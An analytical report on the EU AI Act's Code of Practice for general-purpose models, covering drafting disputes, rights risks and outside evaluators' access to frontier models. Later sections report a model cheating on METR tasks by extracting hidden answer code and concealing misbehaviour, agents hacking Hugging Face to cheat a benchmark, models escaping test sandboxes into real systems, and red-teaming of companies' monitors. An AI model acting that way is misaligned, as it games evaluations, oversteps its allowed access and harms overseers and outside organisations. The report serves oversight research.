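Industry groups were still divided over the final text. CCIA Europe complained of a "disproportionate burden" on providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions on* (2025). The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed a closer fit with the Act (BSA, 2025). The German digital association Bitkom (2025) also found the Code simpler and closer to the Act, but still wanted changes to testing duties it considered very broad and vague.

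Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code. Either the "red line" on grey-box and white-box access was less firm than it sounded, or companies were confident enough that the words "as appropriate" would let them keep such access rare.

### Did US companies get privileged access to the drafting?

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the final Code came out, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access. Nemitz had retired that year as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked at the non-profit The Future Society. They alleged that these companies had bilateral meetings, alone saw the latest text, and used this access to press for a weaker Code.

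The charge fits with other criticism. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, concluded that big technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, a paper for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters warned that under the influence of large US companies the Code might merely legitimise what companies already did. He also thought the March draft left the role of external evaluations unclear.

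The drafters disclosed their separate meetings with providers, listing provider workshops among the features of the process in both the second and the third draft. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs also planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, which partly answers later criticism of the separate meetings. It was reasonable to consult the providers closely, since they would have to carry out the rules and knew what was technically feasible.

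Exclusive access to the text would be more serious. The public saw no new draft between 11 March and 10 July, so anyone with an advance copy could have argued over wording that the roughly one thousand other participants didn't know existed. Nemitz and Oueslati did not publish a document or name the companies that had supposedly seen the text. The papers in the German register don't support the allegation either, because each responds to a draft that was already public.

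Companies could also exert influence without special access by threatening not to sign the Code. It would have looked like a failure if the leading developers had refused, and industry openly used this. In December 2024, CCIA Europe warned that adherence was "seriously at risk" without major improvements, and the ten associations repeated in May that the draft could deter participation. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that Meta had announced as early as February 2025 that it would not sign. They complained that some officials were measuring success by signatures, which let companies dilute the text by threatening to refuse.

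## What did rights groups and safety organisations ask for, and what did they get?

Rights groups and safety organisations both wanted compulsory outside evaluation before release, and the final Code kept that requirement. Rights groups also wanted every signatory to assess its models for discrimination, privacy violations and other harm to fundamental rights. They got only part of this. A signatory must consider these risks, but it decides for itself whether they are systemic, and it needs an outside evaluator for them only if it decides they are.

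Most of the groups' papers respond to the third draft, of 11 March 2025. That draft made outside assessment compulsory, which the groups mostly welcomed, but it moved risks to fundamental rights to an optional list, which alarmed them.

### Support for outside evaluation

CDT Europe, the European branch of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, responded on 18 March with *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The group criticised most of the draft's safety section but welcomed the stronger requirement for independent assessments and wanted the drafters to keep it. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, was also pleased that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves from these assessments. She called outside assessment "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful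 scrutiny". But she thought the safeguards overall were much weaker than in the first draft, with fewer risks in scope and less protection for whistleblowers.

The fullest case came from *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which the think tank interface published on 20 March. The paper also reflects thinking on the safety side because of Oueslati's work for The Future Society. It pointed out that EU law already requires third parties to check medical devices and machines, and that very large online platforms undergo outside scrutiny every year even though the field of assessing them is young. It argued that self-assessment is especially unreliable for AI models because testers are so free to choose their methods.

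They also argued on economic grounds that independent assessments would let small European firms find out whether the American models they build on are robust. A carmaker can demand safety certificates from its suppliers, but these firms usually have to accept a model as offered or do without it. The assessments only help if firms can see the results, though, and under the Code firms mostly depend on evaluators to publish them.

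WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, was much less satisfied. On 28 March, it objected that companies could avoid outside assessment by citing their own expertise or a "similarly safe" model (WITNESS, 2025). The complaint about expertise seems to fit the December draft better, since Microsoft criticised the March draft for making outside assessment compulsory. The objection to the "similarly safe" exemption was well founded, and the exemption is still in the Code.

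WITNESS wanted third-party assessment by default for all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk. That would go far beyond Article 55, and there are too few evaluators even for systemic-risk models.

Supporters of outside evaluation had reason to worry that the requirement would be dropped. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), there were discussions about removing it before the final Code made outside evaluation compulsory in most cases.

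### Two letters to the Commission

In late March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025). They complained that companies could now choose whether to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" between Parliament, member states and the Commission. They wanted Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

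The signatories were:

- Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament
- Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency
- four other sitting members of the Parliament: Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky
- two former members, Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov.

They belonged to four political groups, from the centre-right to the Greens, so the complaint was cross-party. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators thought they had agreed about rights, although a court would give more weight to the text of the Act. It did not mention outside evaluation, so it doesn't help settle industry's claim that legislators had rejected compulsory third-party testing.

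Soon afterwards, 16 organisations and individuals sent Virkkunen their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The copy is undated, but it refers to the negotiators' letter as published on 25 March. The signatories included the rights groups CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19, 5Rights Foundation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the campaign group Avaaz and the European Writers' Council. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which had both campaigned for testing models for large-scale dangers, also signed.

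This is the clearest evidence that the rights groups and safety organisations worked together. The safety organisations backed a complaint about fundamental rights and child protection, and the rights groups didn't ask for any of the safety risks to be removed from the compulsory list. Several other well-known organisations did not sign, including the digital rights groups Access Now and EDRi and the safety groups SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, but their absence doesn't show that they disagreed.

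The letter also said the list of risks affected outside evaluation, because if companies chose which rights risks to assess, independent assessors would see only those. CDT Europe had raised the same problem about a week earlier, noting that nothing required assessors to look for mistakes or gaps in a company's selection.

### Why did the drafters move the rights risks?

The drafters gave three reasons. They wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They thought that rights risks arose more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. And they read the Act's definition of systemic risk as covering only risks that come from the most advanced capabilities.

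The joint letter's signatories answered the first point by examining the frameworks, and wrote that all but one made no serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. This is a strong reply, because companies' existing practices can't determine what the law requires of them. But the signatories also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to cut the Code down so that more companies would sign.

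#### Should the makers of products deal with rights risks?

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that people use general-purpose models in many ways that the developer does not directly know about, so responsibility should lie with the companies that build on them. The drafters also pointed to other laws. CDT Europe went through these and found gaps in each:

| Law | Gap, according to CDT |
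|---|---|
| AI Act's rules for AI systems | Many products fall outside the high-risk category, and the maker of a high-risk product often cannot fix a fault in the model |
| General Data Protection Regulation | How it applies to models is still under discussion, and companies mostly choose their own safeguards |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments are compulsory only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
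| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeepers" and does not require any assessment of fundamental rights |

An online shop's chatbot might give worse answers to customers who write in a minority dialect. The chatbot would probably not be high-risk, so the AI Act wouldn't require the shop to assess its effect on rights. A recruitment tool built on the same model would be high-risk, but its maker can't retrain the model and may know little about the training data. If the fault is in the model, the model's developer is best placed to find it.

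The drafters still had a point, because a model's bias may do little harm in a travel app and a great deal in recruitment, and the developer can't test every product. But that is a reason to test both the model and the products built on it. The joint letter's signatories noted that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks even when other companies have duties of their own.

#### Does the definition leave rights risks out?

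The third reason is the hardest to answer. Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Small, old models can discriminate too, so the drafters could argue that discrimination is not specific to the most advanced ones.

Benifei and colleagues argued that the drafters had confused the question of whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, which may depend on its capabilities, with the question of which risks its provider must then assess. On their reading, the provider must assess any systemic risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. They also cited case law under which the legislature must settle the essential rules itself, so a code can't narrow them later.

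Their letter quotes the definition's reference to fundamental rights but omits its opening words about high-impact capabilities. Those words apply to the risk itself, so the drafters didn't invent the condition. But recital 110 names harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the possible systemic risks. Including discrimination there would make little sense if it could never meet the definition.

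CDT Europe argued more practically that some rights risks do grow with capability. It cited research on African-American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This example meets the drafters' own test, though it doesn't show that every kind of bias gets worse as models improve.

The most convincing reading is therefore that a risk to rights can be systemic if advanced capabilities cause it or make it materially worse, and that someone has to check whether they do. The final Code largely adopts this reading but leaves the check to the company that provides the model.

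### How the final appendices divide the risks

The drafters renumbered the appendices, so the appendix numbers in the letters don't match those in the final text. In the March draft, Appendix 1.1 listed the compulsory risks and Appendix 1.2 the optional ones. In the final Code, Appendix 1.4 lists the compulsory risks, which are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.1 now lists five broad types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

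A signatory can't simply ignore Appendix 1.1. Under Measure 2.1 in the text by Samwald and colleagues, it must:

1. compile a list of risks that could come from its model and be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images
2. analyse the nature and sources of each risk on that list
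3. decide which of them are systemic.

The last step applies the Act's definition, so it keeps the condition that the rights groups objected to, that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. But that condition now applies at the end of a compulsory search for risks.

Suppose a company finds that its new model scores job applications eight points lower when the cover letter is in a minority dialect. If a much weaker model had a seven-point gap two years ago, the company can argue that the problem isn't specific to advanced capabilities and leave it off the final list of systemic risks. That argument is much harder to make if the older model's gap was only two points. Once the company accepts that the risk is systemic, it must analyse the risk fully, decide whether it is acceptable and look for an outside evaluator who understands discrimination.

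Companies don't have to decide whether the four risks in Appendix 1.4 are systemic, so biosecurity specialists, hackers, experts on AI control and people who study persuasion can expect fairly predictable demand for outside evaluations. A sociolinguist or a discrimination lawyer gets work only if a company concludes that its model poses a systemic risk in their field. Soder and Oueslati argued that a firm duty to use outsiders would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. If so, evaluators of rights risks have much less certainty.

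The definition of harmful manipulation partly makes up for this by mentioning democratic processes, fundamental rights and exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. An outside evaluator could therefore test whether a model persuades some groups more effectively than others, but not whether it discriminates between them when screening job applications.

The company must describe in its Model Report how it looked for risks under Appendix 1.1, so the AI Office can question an omission. The AI Office or the scientific panel can also tell companies that a risk deserves attention, and signatories must take this into account. But CDT Europe's complaint about outside assessors still holds, because under Appendix 3.5 their job is to test a model for a given risk, not to review the company's list of risks. The assessors might find something unexpected anyway, since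 the Code requires evaluations to include some open-ended testing.

The drafters still held their narrower reading. In their statement on the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If it does, companies will find it easier to leave rights risks off their lists.

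### Hugging Face wanted a shorter list

Hugging Face criticised the list from the opposite direction, on behalf of open developers. Its *EU AI Act* (2025), published on 13 March, accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers could measure. Hugging Face wanted the other three risks moved to the optional list, at least until the next review of the Code.

It gave a different reason for each. On biological risk, it cited a study that found no immediate danger from the models of the time. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in problems such as online misinformation. It also noted that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" to suit themselves. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

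It argued that without an agreed scientific method, nobody could prove that they had assessed these risks properly. A large company could always produce some loosely related test results, while small, open teams that relied on shared science could not.

The objection about loss of control is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face itself, in July 2026. People did regain control, but calling the risk science fiction is no longer reasonable. The argument about methods is stronger, especially for manipulation. Even so, under the Code's preamble, signatories should take particular care with risks that science can't yet fully assess, and poor methods are a reason to improve the tests and report the uncertainty.

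Hugging Face also doubted the drafters' assurance that the rules would affect only 5 to 15 companies, because small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on open ones. Marcus disagreed. She cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 25 models fell under the rules, and argued that testing, monitoring and transparency cost little compared with the computing power to train such a model. Hugging Face was right that the number could grow, but anyone who can pay for that much computing power can probably also pay for some testing.

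The final Code lets smaller companies write less detailed Model Reports, but they still have to assess all four risks.

### Deep access for a few or openness for many?

Pour Demain, where Jimmy Farrell worked, focused on how much of a model evaluators could see. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks, and looked for secure ways to let them do so. Alejandro Tlaie later joined Charnock and colleagues in proposing the three access levels.

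A policy brief by Pour Demain asked for black-box, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access, according to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*. De facto white-box access generally means running tests on a model's internals without being able to take the weights away, and outside-the-box access means information such as documentation and training data. OpenMined develops technology for this kind of secure access, so it is not a neutral source. The brief's approach is close to what Appendix 3.4 now allows.

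Soder and Oueslati also favoured vetted evaluators. They wanted the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme so that companies would trust evaluators enough to share sensitive information.

CDT Europe and WITNESS were more concerned with what the public and product makers could learn than with logits, weights or helpful-only versions, which the rights groups' papers on the March draft don't discuss. CDT Europe objected that the December draft had encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions where needed, whereas the March draft required publication only where necessary to deal with systemic risk. It thought this made secrecy the default. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, also thought the draft was moving away from transparency and fundamental rights. Hugging Face wanted companies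 to share evaluation results and data openly so that smaller developers could use them.

These demands don't really conflict, since the right form of access depends on the risk. Only a few trusted people should have a version of a model that will help design a pathogen. To find out whether a model treats people worse when they use Romanian or a regional dialect, it is better to have many testers from different communities, and the public version is often enough.

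Measure 3.5 of the Code could accommodate both, because it lets companies admit more researchers to the public version than to the helpful-only one. But it ties free access to a particular systemic risk. If a company decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, researchers who study discrimination have no clear claim to free access or to the promise against retaliation. So the dispute over the list affects researchers after release as well as evaluators before it.

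METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the Code, for the safety framework that signatories must write. METR stated that the template did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, so it cannot be taken as METR's position on the disputed clauses.

### How the groups judged the result

In July 2025, Benifei told the IAPP that important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright had made it into the final draft, and that companies had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code" (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). But he also joined a group of members of the Parliament who accused the Commission of allowing provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute and those on assessing and mitigating risk to be weakened.

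Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomed both the external evaluations and the inclusion of risks to fundamental rights. Its praise for the latter is slightly generous, because the Code only requires companies to consider those risks.

In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS called the final text more balanced but still wanted a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation. The article also praised the Code for requiring third-party audits, but the Code requires outside tests of the model, not audits of the company.

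WITNESS also criticised closed-door meetings with industry during the drafting. By contrast, *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, praised the chairs' openness and thanked them for a workshop with civil society. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), others also found the process inclusive but struggled with its speed and the technical knowledge it required. This would have been particularly hard for groups with one policy officer and no engineers.

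The Act's Advisory Forum is meant to give outside groups, including civil society, a formal way to advise the Commission. In April 2026, Statewatch and other organisations complained to the AI Office about delays and limited transparency in setting up the forum, in their *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

The table compares the main demands with the final Code. Some groups made a demand outright, while others objected to a draft or asked the drafters to keep something.

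| Demand | Who made it | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep outside evaluation before release compulsory for systemic-risk models | CDT, Soder and Oueslati | Compulsory for each systemic risk, with exemptions | Met |
| Exempt a company only if a four-week search finds no assessor | Soder and Oueslati | A public call open for 20 business days is an example of a search, but similarly safe or safer models are also exempt | Partly met |
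| Remove the exemption for similarly safe models | WITNESS | The exemption remains, with detailed conditions | Not met |
| Require third-party assessment for all general-purpose models | WITNESS | Only for models with systemic risk | Not met |
| Make assessment of fundamental-rights risks compulsory | CDT, Benifei and colleagues, the 16 signatories of the joint letter | Companies must consider them but decide whether they are systemic | Partly met |
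| Have outside assessors check which risks the company selected | CDT | No such duty | Not met |
| Include effects on society and affected people in every assessment | WITNESS | Community consultations and interviews are examples of methods | Partly met |
| Give evaluators more than black-box access | Tlaie and Farrell | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | Partly met |
| Accredit evaluators through the AI Office | Soder and Oueslati | No accreditation, though the AI Office began work on requirements for evaluators in 2026 | Not met |
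| Make publication of frameworks and Model Reports the norm | CDT | Summaries only, and only where necessary | Not met |
| Take CBRN, manipulation and loss of control off the compulsory list | Hugging Face | All three remain | Not met |
| Encourage companies to share evaluation results and data | Hugging Face | The preamble supports sharing methods and relevant information, but there is no duty to publish results | Partly met |
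| Update the Code regularly | Ada Lovelace Institute, Hugging Face | The Commission has promised a review at least every two years | Met |

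## How much access did evaluators get before recent releases?

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators usually tested unreleased models through an API for a few days to several weeks, and the company could normally review what they wrote before publication. Since October, a few groups have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with much deeper access. Most of them are checking whether models act against their developers' wishes, which is mainly relevant to loss of control, one of the four risks the Code requires companies to assess.

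### The tests on record

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025, as Charnock and colleagues noted. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time. The institute tested an early snapshot, so the model could still change afterwards. Anthropic therefore tried to reproduce the evaluators' initial findings on the final version.

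These details about the snapshot come from the Future of Life Institute, which in November 2025 compared the testing of eight companies' flagship models with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code. The institute used company documents and the companies' answers to a survey. It gave no scores and did not cover Mistral. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Two METR reports give the clearest picture of evaluator access in 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models. The other report, published on 26 June (METR, 2026), covers a single release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

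| Model | Named outside testers | Longest access | Version and information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | Early snapshots | After company review and possible redaction |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes | Two to three weeks | Early and final versions, a helpful-only version, filters off | Company approval for work done before release |
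| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | None | Three to five weeks | Preview version, filters off | Google's own experts rated the outputs and wrote the reports |
| Grok 4 (2025) | None | Over five weeks | Version without safety training or filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February to March 2026) | METR | Within a one-month window | Raw chains of thought, non-public evidence about the companies' controls | Companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose |
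| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not given | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chains of thought | OpenAI's approval required |

All the access listed in the table is close to AL1, the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. xAI appears to have given testers the most access in 2025, with over five weeks on a version without safeguards. However, it did not name the testers, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the time. GPT-5's testers had about half as long, but their work is easier to judge because METR published a full report.

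Microsoft's AI Red Team, one of GPT-5's nine testers, would not count as independent under the Code because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. The outside testing finished after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. The Code allows this, since its deadline is the model's release on the EU market, but the outside testers could not have warned of a danger inside the company in time.

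For most other 2026 releases, the public evidence is thinner. METR's list of its updates includes only one other pre-release evaluation of a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a summary dated 22 September, and none of a 2026 model from Google, xAI or Mistral. Other groups may well have tested those models, and some of that work may be under non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind took part in a pilot with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). That arrangement goes further than the Code, which bans a company from storing or analysing such prompts without permission.

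#### Access to documents and staff

Evaluators got deeper access to information than to the models. In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, the company supplied unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

Reviews based on this kind of access can be critical of the developer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risks from AI systems automating research were acceptably low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, which an evaluator could not have discovered by only prompting the model.

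METR staff also attacked the companies' internal monitoring systems, which are meant to detect misbehavior by AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems in early 2026. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This suggests that skilled people with the right access can find something useful in three weeks (15 business days), which is less time than the Code's example, though it does not show what they missed.

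### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Code's terms

GPT-5.6 Sol is the easiest 2026 release to compare with the Code, because METR listed what it received.

| The Code's terms | METR's account |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of each systemic risk | Capabilities relevant to loss of control. No tests of biological risk, large-scale cyber offence or manipulation |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | A "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails |
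| Chains of thought | Yes, in raw form |
| Activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate | Not among the items OpenAI provided |
| Relevant information | A set-up guide, answers to a risk questionnaire, some benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents |
| Adequate time | No duration given |
| No storage or analysis of test data without permission | Not mentioned |

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's test results hard to interpret. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success,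 and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it left out those attempts.

METR did not trust any of these numbers. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the general trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Using a company's scores is reasonable when an evaluator's own method fails, but it made METR's assessment of one of the most important questions less independent of OpenAI's own testing than a reader might assume.

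More time might have helped METR repair the tasks, but it would not have solved the other problem METR described. OpenAI had caught the model concealing misbehaviour, which METR found mildly reassuring because worse tendencies would probably also have come to light. But if a later model looked better behaved, METR thought a traditional evaluation before release could not show whether it had improved or had only learned to avoid detection, and that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

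METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post before publication. Both sides understood informally that the review was only to check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

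The risk pilot earlier in the year had better terms. Companies could approve or withhold non-public evidence but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to provide, and readers learn much more from it than from a general note that redactions took place.

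### What the companies had promised

The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses scores to compare what companies have promised, not how their models were tested. Researchers at SaferAI rated the safety frameworks published by twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and a reason for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

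*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised far more just by matching what others had already promised. For risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to model testing, the median was 17%, and a company that adopted the best existing commitments would have scored 39%.

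These low scores do not show that the companies did poor testing, because the standard came from industries with decades of practice and a company can do more than it has put in writing. The study's more useful finding for outside evaluation is that companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it very hard to establish later that they broke a promise. Appendix 3.4 of the Code has the same weakness.

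Newer frameworks are more complete. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes still lacked "genuinely independent audits".

### Why the public cannot tell who complied

Giving evaluators five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have breached the Code, even though that was only a quarter of the suggested time. The model came out after the duties began to apply in August 2025, so Anthropic needed either an outside evaluation or an exemption for each systemic risk. If it judged Sonnet 4.5 similarly safe to an earlier Claude model for loss of control, it didn't need an outside test for that risk, and the short tests were voluntary. If it claimed no exemption, it would have to explain why five days was adequate.

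Anthropic's explanation would be in its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The public sees at most a summary of that report. Companies may also have hired evaluators they never named, as Google and xAI did in 2025.

The table includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were on the market before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider had to comply from the model's release, but the Commission could not impose fines until several weeks later.

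Public documents therefore make it much easier to show that an outside test happened than to show that a required test did not. A company could remove most of the doubt by adding a short table to its system card (the document that companies publish about a new model). For each risk, the table would list the evaluator and the number of days, or the exemption the company relied on. None of this would reveal a trade secret. Until companies publish this information, only the AI Office can check whether required tests took place, and its August 2026 questions about outside evaluations suggest that it has started checking.

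### When models under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into real organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Most safeguards aim to prevent misuse, but in these incidents the people running the tests had not asked the models to do any of this.

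Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 31 August it announced that it had resumed them with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, which said three Claude models were involved.

At least some of the weaknesses were on the evaluators' side. Misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a typical cyber test, the evaluator's software passes the model's commands to a set of practice computers. If a misconfiguration lets one of them reach the internet, the model can attack a real company while it appears to be working on the exercise.

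Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does not prevent this, because API access only protects the model from the evaluator. The Code requires evaluators to have appropriate information security, which suggests locked laptops and encrypted files. Anyone testing an agent that can hack more urgently needs a test environment with no route to outside systems, someone watching the run and a way to stop it at once. The AI Office could say so when it sets out what qualifies an evaluator.

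Ordinary security also matters. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believed the attackers had seen nothing sensitive. A stolen key to a helpful-only version of an unreleased model would have been far worse.

The incidents are a reason for caution over access, because evaluators learn most about a model's capabilities from a version with few safeguards, which is also the version most likely to do damage if the isolation fails. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own agents, so the incidents don't justify giving outsiders less access in general. It would be better to let evaluators use the most dangerous versions only in environments that someone else has checked first.

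Suppose a signatory to the Code halts outside cyber testing in July, in a move like Anthropic's, and wants to release a much more capable model in August. The exemption for companies that search for evaluators and fail to find them does not obviously cover a company that has evaluators and has suspended them. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer for cyber offence, the company should delay the release or arrange a safe test.

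Outsiders also had limited time to find out what had gone wrong. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details.

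### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

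The terms were harder to agree on. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that only new evaluators needed its approval. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, one source thought that Anthropic's position had softened.

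#### Anthropic

A week later, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they generally cannot see the models' architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

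METR's access is described as "comparable to an employee's", but it surprisingly excludes architecture details. Anthropic worries that METR, which works with its competitors, might leak them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the question really requires it. METR's team works separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

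Anthropic is developing three levels of access for external evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

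#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task.

| Evaluator | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records. Free conversation only with pre-approved staff |
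| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots and records from that run. METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and researchers. No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Deep access to internal models and systems. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

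If Goodfire publishes what it learns from the models' internals, it may provide the first public evidence of how well white-box access works on a leading closed model. However, its work is more about helping OpenAI fix problems than judging whether a model is safe to release.

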